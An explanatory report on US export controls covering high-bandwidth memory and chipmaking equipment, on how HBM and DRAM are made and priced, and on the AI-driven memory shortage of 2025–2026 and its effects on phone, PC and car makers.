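# Chip export controls and the shortages of memory and power devices

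## What are the chips at issue, and how do export controls reach them?

An export control is a rule that requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to limit China's access to the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those processors. AI processors cannot work without memory to supply data and electronics to supply power, and in 2026 buyers were short of both.

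The memory is either high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right beside the processor, or conventional DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard working memory of phones, computers, servers and cars. The electronics depend on power devices, semiconductors that switch or convert electric power.

### Inside an AI server

Mains electricity reaches a rack of AI servers as alternating current at a few hundred volts, and a power supply unit converts it to direct current at around 50 volts. Transistors in that unit switch the current on and off many thousands of times a second, while diodes let it flow in only one direction. Many of the transistors are MOSFETs, the usual fast silicon switches. Designers use silicon carbide for higher voltages and gallium nitride for faster switching, which allows a smaller unit. IGBTs, slower switches for large currents at high voltage, are mostly used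 further upstream, in the backup systems that keep a data centre running during a power cut.

Copper bars carry the 50-volt supply to the circuit boards, where more converters step it down in stages to the volt or less that a processor runs on. Power equals voltage times current, so a processor using 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amps. At 48 volts, the same power takes about 21 amps. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so sending the power through the same copper at 0.8 volts would waste 3,600 times as much as at 48. Board designers therefore place the last converters, small power stages built from MOSFETs, around each processor and within a few centimetres of it. These parts cost little compared with the processor, but the board cannot ship without them.

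The board holds two kinds of processor. The central processing unit (CPU) runs the operating system, prepares data and assigns work, and its memory is conventional DRAM. AI servers need a lot of DRAM. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes, roughly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The accelerator, a processor built for AI computation, does most of the arithmetic, and its memory is HBM. In *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, expects that a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM by 2027. Servers also hold NAND flash, a third kind of memory chip, which keeps its data without power and is used for long-term storage.

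### Wafers, dies and nodes

Chip factories make chips on thin discs called wafers. Wafers for memory chips are silicon and measure 300 millimetres across. Machines print the same circuit many times on each wafer, and a saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. Some dies fail, and the share that work is called the yield. The yield determines how many dies a factory can sell from a given number of wafers.

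HBM adds a second round of losses, because its makers stack dies and one bad joint can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve dies is attached correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of stacks work (0.99¹²). At 98% per die, the figure drops to 78%. Headlines about "HBM chips" are also easy to misread, because "chip" can mean a die or a stack. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, and if each stack held eight DRAM dies, one accelerator would need 64 dies. A shipment of 64 million "HBM chips" would then be enough for one million accelerators if the chips were dies, or eight million if they were stacks, before any losses in packaging.

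The industry ranks processor factories by process node, such as 7, 5 or 3 nanometres. The number once matched a physical dimension of the transistor but is now a label for a generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, each using less power. Processors made at the smaller nodes are called advanced logic, and they were the original target of the US controls.

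Memory chips are measured differently from logic chips. A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a single transistor controls access to it. Much of the difficulty is in making a narrow capacitor that still holds enough charge. DRAM makers name their generations with letters (1x, 1y, 1z, then 1a, 1b and 1c), all between 10 and 20 nanometres. Flash makers count layers, because they stack cells vertically. US law adopted these separate measures. Under the October 2022 rules, a chip was "advanced-node" at 16 or 14 nanometres and below for logic, 18 nanometres and below for DRAM, and 128 layers and above for flash. In December 2024, the Commerce Department changed the DRAM test to use cell size and memory density.

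The node thresholds in export controls do not catch power devices, whose makers mostly use older factories. A transistor that has to block 650 volts or carry 50 amps needs thickness and area, which shrinking would take away. Buyers compare the voltage a device can block, its resistance when switched on and the energy it loses at each switch.

### How an HBM stack is built

To make an HBM stack, a manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each die on a DRAM wafer and fills them with copper, forming vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It grinds the back of the wafer until the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, which exposes the copper and keeps the finished stack low. It then stacks the dies, commonly eight or twelve, and connects them electrically. The bottom layer is a base die, a logic chip that passes signals between the DRAM and the processor.

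A packaging company then mounts several stacks and a processor side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very fine wiring. The leading process is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In the December 2024 analysis *Export Controls and HBM*, Wang put TSMC's share of the world's CoWoS capacity at about 90%.

HBM is fast because it sits close to the processor. A standard DRAM module exchanges data with the CPU over 64 data lines, because the circuit board has little room for more. An HBM3 stack has 1,024, since each has only a few millimetres to cross. If every line carries 6.4 gigabits a second, the module delivers 64 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or about 51 gigabytes a second, and the stack delivers 819. The memory cells work the same way in both, so HBM's sixteenfold advantage here comes from the wiring. The shorter wires also use less energy per bit.

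The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1994 for the growing gap between processor speed and memory speed, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) recounts. The American chip designer AMD and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix developed HBM in response. SK Hynix made the first HBM in 2013, and it went on sale in 2015 in an AMD graphics chip for video games. Demand was small for years, and Samsung disbanded its HBM team in 2019, according to Wang. Large AI models then increased demand. The first HBM has been followed by HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and, in 2026, HBM4.

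HBM now makes up a large part of the cost of making an accelerator. For Nvidia's H100, Wang attributes about half of the cost to HBM, 40% to making and packaging the logic, and the rest to other materials. These are analysts' estimates, but AI Frontiers also puts HBM at half the cost of AI chips generally. The HBM stack leaves the memory factory as a finished product and is combined with the processor only later, so a government can control its sale separately from the processor's.

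### Who makes them

Three companies dominate DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In the third quarter of 2026 they took 38%, 29% and 21% of worldwide DRAM revenue, according to Counterpoint. Their combined 88% is less than the 95% of global supply that CSIS gives them, mostly because of CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's main DRAM maker, which had 9%. Smaller Taiwanese firms such as Nanya and Winbond sell older types of DRAM. Nanya's revenue for the quarter was $4.18 billion, against Samsung's $72.8 billion, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). These shares measure revenue, so they are higher for companies that sell a lot of expensive HBM. The three leaders accounted for 97% of HBM wafer production in early 2026, according to AI Frontiers.

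China's other large memory maker is YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), which makes NAND flash.

More companies make power devices. The largest is Infineon of Germany, and others include onsemi in the United States, STMicroelectronics in Europe, and Mitsubishi Electric, Fuji Electric and ROHM in Japan. Nexperia, a Dutch company that China's Wingtech bought in 2019, makes huge numbers of simple diodes and small MOSFETs. China also has sizeable producers of its own, including Innoscience, which makes gallium nitride devices.

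### Four legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, which form part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first has to establish whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning under US jurisdiction, and then whether sending it to a particular customer for a particular purpose requires a licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns against confusing the two questions, because many items under US jurisdiction need no licence. Where a sale does need one, BIS often applies a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement works as a ban.

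The most familiar export control applies to listed items. BIS's Commerce Control List describes products by their technical properties and gives each a code. In December 2024 BIS (2024) announced a new entry, 3A090.c, for HBM above a set ratio of bandwidth to area. A stack that meets this description needs a licence for any buyer in China, whatever the buyer makes, though an exception announced with the entry lets some sales go ahead without an individual licence.

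BIS can also restrict exports to companies on the Entity List, which names organisations that, in the US government's view, pose a risk to its national security or foreign policy. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, generally decides who goes on the list. Each entry has its own licence requirement, which can cover every item subject to the EAR. YMTC has been on the list since December 2022, so an American supplier may need a licence to send it a replacement valve for one of its machines, though the same valve could go to another Chinese factory without one.

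An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. The main example is section 744.23 of the regulations, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item will help make chips at a plant in China that produces advanced-node chips. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement just by not asking. For chipmaking equipment and materials, the exporter needs a licence even if it cannot find out what the plant makes.

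CXMT comes under this section, as CSIS points out, and is not on the Entity List. Its suppliers therefore have to consider which plant an item is going to, whereas YMTC's suppliers need only check the customer's name. BIS presumes denial if a Chinese company owns the plant, and presumes approval if the owner is headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

All three instruments would be weak if they covered only goods from American factories, since most HBM comes from South Korea. The foreign direct product rule deals with this by bringing an item made abroad under US jurisdiction if the maker used certain US technology or software, or equipment derived from them. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from CSIS, gives an example from 2020, when the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, on the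 ground that TSMC's production relied heavily on US equipment. Samsung also makes its HBM stacks with American tools, so a stack that goes from Korea to China is subject to the EAR, and the listed-item control applies to it. Under an older test, a foreign product generally comes under US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few embargoed countries.

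In December 2024, BIS extended the rule again for chipmaking equipment. A foreign machine can now fall under US jurisdiction if it contains even one chip made with US technology. CSIS thought this could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world, since nearly all contain such a chip. BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, chiefly Japan and the Netherlands, but not exports from South Korea.

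### Lists that limit buying

Some US lists that name Chinese chipmakers are not export controls. The best known is the Pentagon's list of companies it considers Chinese military companies, called the 1260H list after the section of a defence law that created it. The Pentagon may not award contracts to listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers either. The list does not require an American firm to get a licence to sell a machine to CXMT, nor does it stop a phone maker from buying CXMT's memory.

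The two kinds of list are easy to confuse. The Pentagon runs the narrower one and added CXMT to it in January 2025, although AI Frontiers attributes the listing to BIS and describes the list as affecting only the Pentagon's own dealings. CXMT and YMTC both came off the list briefly in February 2026, without explanation, according to CSIS. The June 2026 update named 80 parent companies, including both memory makers, according to TechNews' *美更新中國軍工企業清單！長鑫、長江、中際旭創入列* (2026). On August 28, CXMT sued the Pentagon over its listing, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). A listing can hurt a company outside defence contracts by putting off investors and partners. Chinese technology firms also feared that tougher sanctions would follow, according to Liu's *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese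 tech firms* (2026).

Congress has also passed a wider procurement ban. From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from CXMT, YMTC or SMIC, China's largest maker of logic chips. This ban too restricts only government purchases, so the export controls still govern what American companies can sell abroad.

### The main US steps, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: BIS imposes controls on advanced computing chips, on supercomputers and on the equipment for making advanced chips, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
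- December 2022: BIS adds YMTC to the Entity List.
- October 2023: BIS adjusts the thresholds for processors and widens the set of countries in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and adds more equipment in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- December 2024: BIS brings in the HBM control and new foreign direct product rules for equipment, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A companion rule puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List. Exporters have until December 31 to comply with the HBM control.
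- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced processors. In May, under the new Trump administration, it announces that it will not enforce the scheme.
- September 2025: BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more. It suspends the rule in November, and a year later prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
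- December 2025: The Trump administration decides to let China buy Nvidia's H200 accelerator, which comes with its HBM already attached.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for advanced processors in data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The new control leaves out HBM sold separately, and the same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains.

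## Why did the AI boom make ordinary memory scarce?

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron own most of the factories that make HBM and laptop memory, and both start on the same kind of silicon wafer. When AI companies wanted more memory than those factories could make, the three companies gave data centres priority, and makers of phones, computers and cars had to bid for what remained. In October 2025 a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current generation of standard DRAM, cost $8.70 under contract. By September 2026 it cost $48, according to figures from Fortune in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*.

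### How the demand spread

The boom first raised demand for HBM, the memory used in accelerators, because accelerators do most of the computation in training large models. Inference, or running finished models for customers, also takes many ordinary servers, and in late 2025 cloud companies began buying memory for those too. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) cites TrendForce as reporting that orders widened from HBM and the largest server modules to server modules of many sizes.

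AI agents added to this demand. An agent works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs and searching the web, and much of that work runs on CPUs, which use conventional DRAM. Counterpoint's figures in 凤凰网 show cloud companies moving from four accelerators per CPU to two, with one-to-one in prospect. Nvidia's newest racks also have three times as much DRAM per CPU, so the move from four to two means about six times as much conventional DRAM for each accelerator.

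A memory maker can respond by building a factory, but that takes years. Builders have to finish the cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses the machines, before engineers can install them and spend months tuning them. A quicker way is to move existing lines to a finer process, which yields more bits per wafer. Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected most of the industry's growth in 2026 to come from such changes, because new cleanrooms would not be ready. The quickest way is to shift wafers from one product to another. EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* reports that makers were doing this in the second quarter of 2026, moving capacity towards HBM and servers.

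### The trade ratio

A wafer yields far fewer bits as HBM than as conventional DRAM. The vertical wires and the wide connection to the processor take up area, so fewer dies fit on the wafer, and faulty stacking ruins some of those. Micron has put the trade ratio at about three to one for HBM3E against DDR5, meaning that each bit of HBM3E takes wafer capacity that could have produced about three bits of DDR5.

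Suppose the industry has 100 units of wafer capacity, all making conventional DRAM. Each unit of capacity produces one unit of bits, and HBM needs three times as much capacity per bit. If makers move 10 units of capacity to HBM, conventional output falls to 90 and the 10 units produce 3.3 units of HBM. Total output falls by 6.7 to 93.3, although every factory is still running at full capacity.

The proportional loss grows as HBM takes a larger share. If 30 units already make HBM, moving another 10 cuts conventional capacity from 70 to 60, or by 14%. Finer processes offset some of the loss by fitting more bits on each wafer. With 10% more bits per wafer, the 90 units in the first example would produce 99, almost as much as before, but buyers who needed 15% more would still be short. Similarly, output grew in 2026 but demand grew faster. Makers shipped about 4% more bits in the third quarter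 than in the second, according to Counterpoint figures in 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026).

Makers can also shift wafers from phone memory to server modules. This reduces the total number of bits produced only slightly, since both products are conventional DRAM, but phone makers still lose their supply. By late 2026 this was probably the more attractive of the two shifts because it earned more per wafer.

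Because a wafer yields about a third as many gigabits of HBM as of conventional DRAM, HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabit to bring in the same revenue. When DRAM cost 20 to 30 cents a gigabit, the break-even price for HBM was 60 to 90 cents, and HBM sold for more than that. CSIS notes that SK Hynix moved furthest into HBM and its profit margins rose. In October 2026, however, Counterpoint's MS Hwang put DRAM at about $2 a gigabit and HBM4 on its way to $4, according to TechRadar, which raised the break-even price to about $6. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 as only $3 to $5.50. The comparison is rough because the $2 average includes some HBM, but the gap is wide, and HBM's higher packaging costs make it even less profitable relative to DRAM.

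Sales figures fit this calculation. Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网 show that in the third quarter of 2026, revenue from standard DDR memory rose 500% from a year earlier and revenue from LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones and some AI servers, rose almost 400%, while HBM revenue nearly doubled. CSIS traces the consumer shortage to demand for HBM, which explains how the shortage began, but by late 2026 cloud companies were also competing directly with phone and computer makers for conventional DRAM.

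### Why a small shortfall moved prices so far

Price elasticity measures how much less people buy when a price rises. If it is constant at −e, cutting supply to a fraction q of its old level multiplies the price by q^(−1/e). When supply falls by 10%, q is 0.9, and the price rises by 11% if the elasticity is −1, by 23% if it is −0.5, and by 69% if it is −0.2. At −0.1, the price almost triples.

Demand for DRAM is inelastic in the short run because it has no substitute. A phone won't start without it, and a cloud company that has already paid for accelerators and a building will pay a great deal for the last modules it needs. Cloud companies also set the price for everyone else. In January 2026, TrendForce reported in DRAMeXchange's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) that American cloud companies were locking in capacity,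 which forced other buyers to accept higher prices.

The price in this example rises more if one group of buyers doesn't cut back. Suppose data centres take half of all DRAM and keep buying the same amount. The 10% shortfall then becomes a 20% shortfall for everyone else, and if their elasticity is −0.5, the price rises by 56% instead of 23%. Half is a cautious assumption, since CSIS cites estimates that data centres would take 50% to 70% of the memory chips made in 2026.

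### Prices from autumn 2025 to late 2026

Most memory sells at contract prices, which memory makers and their large customers negotiate, usually for a month or a quarter at a time. Spot prices, which traders and small manufacturers pay for immediate delivery, tend to move earlier and more sharply. The table shows TrendForce's figures for changes in conventional DRAM contract prices. The later price figures come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The later revenue figures, which include HBM, come from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

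| Quarter | Contract price against previous quarter | Status of price figure | DRAM industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | Measured | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | Measured | $97.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | Forecast | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | Estimate | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast | Not yet known |

By the first quarter of 2026, contract prices had reached 2.8 to 3 times their level in the third quarter of 2025. If the later figures hold, prices will end 2026 at 5.5 to 6.6 times that level. Revenue grew from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion in the year to the third quarter, mostly because prices rose. Counterpoint's average of $1.90 a gigabit was nearly double the previous boom's peak of about $1 for server modules in 2018, though the two measures do not match exactly.

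Conventional DRAM prices rose most steeply in the first quarter of 2026. In early January TrendForce expected an increase of 55–60% for the quarter, and on February 2 it raised the forecast to 90–95% (TrendForce, 2026). The actual increase was slightly higher than that.

Price rises slowed in the second half of the year. Evertiq reports that TrendForce sees two causes: price ceilings in long-term agreements now cover nearly half of the volume customers buy, and phone and computer makers can't pay much more.

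### Long-term agreements and profits

Under a long-term agreement, a customer commits to buying memory for several years and the maker commits to supplying it, often within a price range. North American cloud companies signed many of these agreements in 2026, then ordered server modules beyond what the agreements covered. Those extra orders were the main reason prices rose in the third quarter, according to TrendForce.

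The agreements protect the companies that have them and leave less for the others. The Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes reported that further agreements would worsen the imbalance in 2027 (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). Module makers, which buy loose chips and sell finished memory sticks, had already received notices from their suppliers. A month later, industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, so this range is unlikely to describe total output. It more plausibly describes the supply left for buyers without agreements.

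Even the protected buyers, the large cloud companies, pay heavily for memory. In *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), TrendForce forecast in August that DRAM and flash together would take 47% of these companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending would grow by 50% in 2027. If spending in 2026 is 100, memory takes 47 and everything else 53. In 2027 spending would be 150, with 102 for memory and 48 for processors, buildings and power. Memory would therefore absorb the entire increase, and the budget for everything else would shrink by about 9%.

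Much of this money became profit for the memory makers. Samsung reported a record company-wide operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, about $80 billion, for the third quarter of 2026. TechRadar reports that SK Hynix and Micron also had record profits. If making a gigabit costs no more than the 20 to 30 cents it once sold for, a maker that sells it for $1.90 keeps roughly 84% to 89% of the price before overheads. HBM costs more to make, so a company's actual margin depends on its product mix.

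That mix also determined which companies gained most. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Samsung's DRAM revenue rose 5.4-fold, SK Hynix's fourfold and Micron's 3.7-fold, according to TrendForce. HBM makes up a larger share of shipments at SK Hynix than at its rivals, which limited the rise in its average price in the second quarter, according to Evertiq. Samsung both makes and uses memory, and its chip business prospered while its phone and network division made an operating loss.

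### Who went without

Phone makers have cut back most visibly. The market research firm IDC measured a record 22% year-on-year drop in worldwide smartphone shipments in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). The table gives IDC's December 2026 forecast, as reported by Gangwar in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) and, for cheap phones, by GeekRadar in *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Values marked "about" follow from IDC's growth rates.

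| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | about 1.09 billion (−14%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | – | 180 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | about $585 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |

Phones under $200 account for the entire expected net fall in phone shipments. Between 2025 and 2027, IDC expects shipments of these phones to fall by 353 million and all phone shipments to fall by about 314 million, so shipments of more expensive phones would rise by about 40 million. Some of those would be the same models at higher prices. IDC expects phone revenue to grow slightly in 2027, to $650 billion, and Apple's shipments to fall by 2.8%, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. The shortage therefore mostly affects people who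 buy the cheapest phones, who either pay more or keep an old phone.

IDC's August forecast (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*) had a larger fall in shipments for 2026 than its December forecast, but since August IDC has cut its figure for 2027 by 72 million phones. Counterpoint is less pessimistic, expecting 81 phones to ship in 2027 for every 100 shipped in 2025 (GeekRadar, 2026, *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025*), while IDC's figures imply 75.

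PC shipments in 2027 would be the lowest since 2005. DRAM can make up 30% of the cost of a laptop's or phone's components, according to CSIS, and Dell, Lenovo and Apple have linked price rises to it. PC brands have also reduced the storage in mainstream models, Evertiq reports. Phone makers are buying only as much flash storage as they need to stay on good terms with suppliers.

Carmakers use less memory than phone makers but find it harder to change suppliers, because they must test new parts at length before using them in vehicles. Nine industry associations warned the US government in 2026 that the shortage could disrupt the production of cars and medical devices. The Swedish telecoms equipment maker Ericsson reported higher costs for its base stations. These reports of cost and risk are weaker evidence than IDC's count of missing phones.

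Small AI companies, universities and some governments need the same server memory as the cloud companies but lack their budgets and multi-year contracts. CSIS expects them to pay more and get less computing power, which would widen the largest firms' lead.

### Other causes

Memory makers had not built enough factories to meet AI demand. In 2023 a glut pushed DRAM prices so low that all three leading makers lost money on memory, and they cut production and investment. Factories that were not started then could not add to supply in 2026. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) attributes part of the shortage to "deliberate capacity discipline", meaning that makers learned from earlier slumps to manage output carefully and let prices reflect scarcity. The makers say they cannot expand quickly. Both accounts can be true, because the decision to cut investment in 2023 limits how much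 they can produce in 2026. There is little sign that makers were holding back finished chips, since their stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter, according to Evertiq.

Makers were also retiring DDR4, the generation before DDR5, which many older products still need. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached a record $27.50 in October 2026, or $3.44 a gigabit. The $48 DDR5 chip cost $3.00 a gigabit, so the older, slower memory had become more expensive for the same capacity. Smaller Taiwanese suppliers filled part of the gap, and revenue at one of them, Nanya, rose 6.7-fold in a year, faster than at any of the three leading makers. Buyers of old memory would probably have faced some shortage even without AI, but the profits from server memory gave the large makers a reason not to return to it. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that they kept cutting output of older types in the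 fourth quarter.

Stockpiling made the shortage worse, though price data alone cannot show by how much. PC makers kept buying aggressively in late 2026 despite weak laptop sales because they feared tighter supply in 2027. Their fear was reasonable because memory makers had been delivering the agreed quantities each quarter but were moving capacity to servers. Such orders make demand look higher than actual use, and buyers can cancel them quickly once prices stop rising.

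In the fourth quarter of 2026, shortages outside the wafer factories, in module components and in packaging and testing capacity, also limited the supply of server memory. US equipment controls on Chinese memory makers may have limited supply as well.

Of these causes, demand for server memory best explains the timing. The 2023 slump and the retirement of DDR4 came earlier, and neither would account for a near-doubling of contract prices in a single quarter. Low investment explains why that demand raised prices but hardly increased output.

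### When could the shortage end?

Forecasts of when the shortage will ease differ partly because some predict when prices will stop rising and others predict when buyers will have enough memory. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. TrendForce's forecast of November 18, 2026, also in EconoTimes, is that conventional DRAM prices will rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, those increases would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

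A week later TrendForce cut its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.153 trillion, still 69% more than in 2026, and said prices might be flat in the second half of 2027, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Some cloud companies had begun to reduce their orders for server memory, but others quickly took up the supply, so TrendForce still expects DRAM to be tight throughout 2027.

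Forecasts of relief in 2028 are based on construction schedules. Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production that year, and Intel's chief executive said early in 2026 that there would be no relief before then. Micron's two new plants in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest, and SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. IDC's December forecast puts relief in the second half of 2028, because makers will probably give the first new capacity to AI and servers. Phone and PC buyers could therefore wait longer than data centres. IDC expects only a slight rebound in PC shipments in 2028, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

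The latest dates forecast for the end of the shortage assume that AI demand will keep growing faster than construction. SK Hynix's chief executive has warned that demand will outpace supply by 2030 even with new factories, and industry sources cited by Gangwar expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030. Memory makers benefit from such warnings, which encourage customers to sign long agreements at high prices. But even TrendForce's forecasts proved too low in early 2026, which is a reason not to dismiss the warnings.

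Cloud companies could end the shortage sooner by spending less. In the flash memory market, they already cut orders for data-centre storage in late 2026 while output was growing, and TrendForce now expects a surplus and falling prices in 2027.

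## What do the controls on high-bandwidth memory forbid, and where did they leak?

Chinese accelerator designers face legal limits on buying HBM as well as high prices. Since December 31, 2024, a company has needed a US licence to send separate HBM stacks to China, and BIS presumes denial if the customer is Chinese. BIS wrote the rule to slow production of accelerators designed in China, which depended on imported HBM. Finished accelerators come under different tests, so some HBM can still reach China legally inside them.

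### Who needs a licence

The rule applies to Korean stacks through an existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips. It covers China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. A seller also needs a licence, wherever the delivery goes, if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

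Other buyers outside those countries usually need no licence, even in parts of the Middle East where an accelerator would require one. Sellers must judge for themselves whether such a buyer plans to pass the memory on. For a plant in China owned by a company from elsewhere, such as an American packaging firm, BIS presumes approval.

### Memory bandwidth density

To control HBM without controlling ordinary DRAM, BIS used memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. If the stack has its own package, the seller uses the package's bandwidth and area instead. Memory above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre falls under entry 3A090.c, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard.

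The first HBM2 stacks measured 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or 92 square millimetres, and delivered 256 gigabytes a second, so their bandwidth density was about 2.8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack is about 11 millimetres square, and Micron's *A perspective shift from computation to cognition* gives its bandwidth as more than 1.2 terabytes a second, so its density is about 9.9.

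| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density (GB/s/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation HBM | 128 | 40 | 3.2 |
| HBM2, original speed | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2, faster version | 307 | 92 | 3.34 |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 121 | 9.9 |

A single DDR5 chip moves about 13 gigabytes a second from a package of roughly 100 square millimetres. That is a bandwidth density of 0.13 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, far below the threshold. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it.

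The table also shows why BIS limited bandwidth per unit of area rather than bandwidth alone. First-generation HBM has half the bandwidth of HBM2 but less than half the area. A simple limit of 200 gigabytes a second would have allowed it, and a designer could have fitted two of the small stacks in place of one larger one, which the limit per unit of area prevents.

Some accounts describe the rule as looser than it is. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes it as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E. In the calculation above, plain HBM2 also exceeds the threshold, and the law firm Covington likewise describes the threshold as HBM2. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gives the limit for exports to China as 3.3, but that figure belongs to an exception with many other conditions.

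### The exception for slower stacks

BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets some stacks go to China without an individual licence if their bandwidth density is below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. By the figures in the table, the original HBM2 qualifies and the faster version is slightly over the limit. HBM2E, which Huawei uses, delivers at least 410 gigabytes a second, so its stacks would need an area above 124 square millimetres to qualify, and they are smaller than that.

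Suppose a Chinese company needs 10,000 HBM2 stacks for a networking chip it has designed. To qualify for the exception to the controls, it must buy them directly from a seller such as Samsung that is based in the United States or an allied country, not through a distributor. Samsung must ship them straight to the packaging plant, which cannot be at a Chinese site that also produces advanced-node chips. The finished chip must be too weak to count as a controlled accelerator.

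If a Chinese firm runs the packaging plant, it must send the finished chips back to Samsung, which counts the stacks inside them. If more than 100 stacks are missing, a discrepancy of over 1%, Samsung must find out why before it delivers the chips or ships that customer any more memory. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of noticing it. An American or allied packaging plant can deliver the chips directly to the designer and confirm the delivery in writing.

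The count is strict by the standards of chip packaging. A plant that ruins 2% of its packages would come up short even without any theft, and the seller would have to account for the scrap. BIS expected the exception to produce only about ten notifications a year.

### Memory attached to a processor

Entry 3A090.c no longer applies to a memory stack once it is packaged with a processor, provided that processing is the package's "dominant function". BIS reasoned that other parts of the entry already control the finished accelerator. A stack attached only to an interface chip remains controlled.

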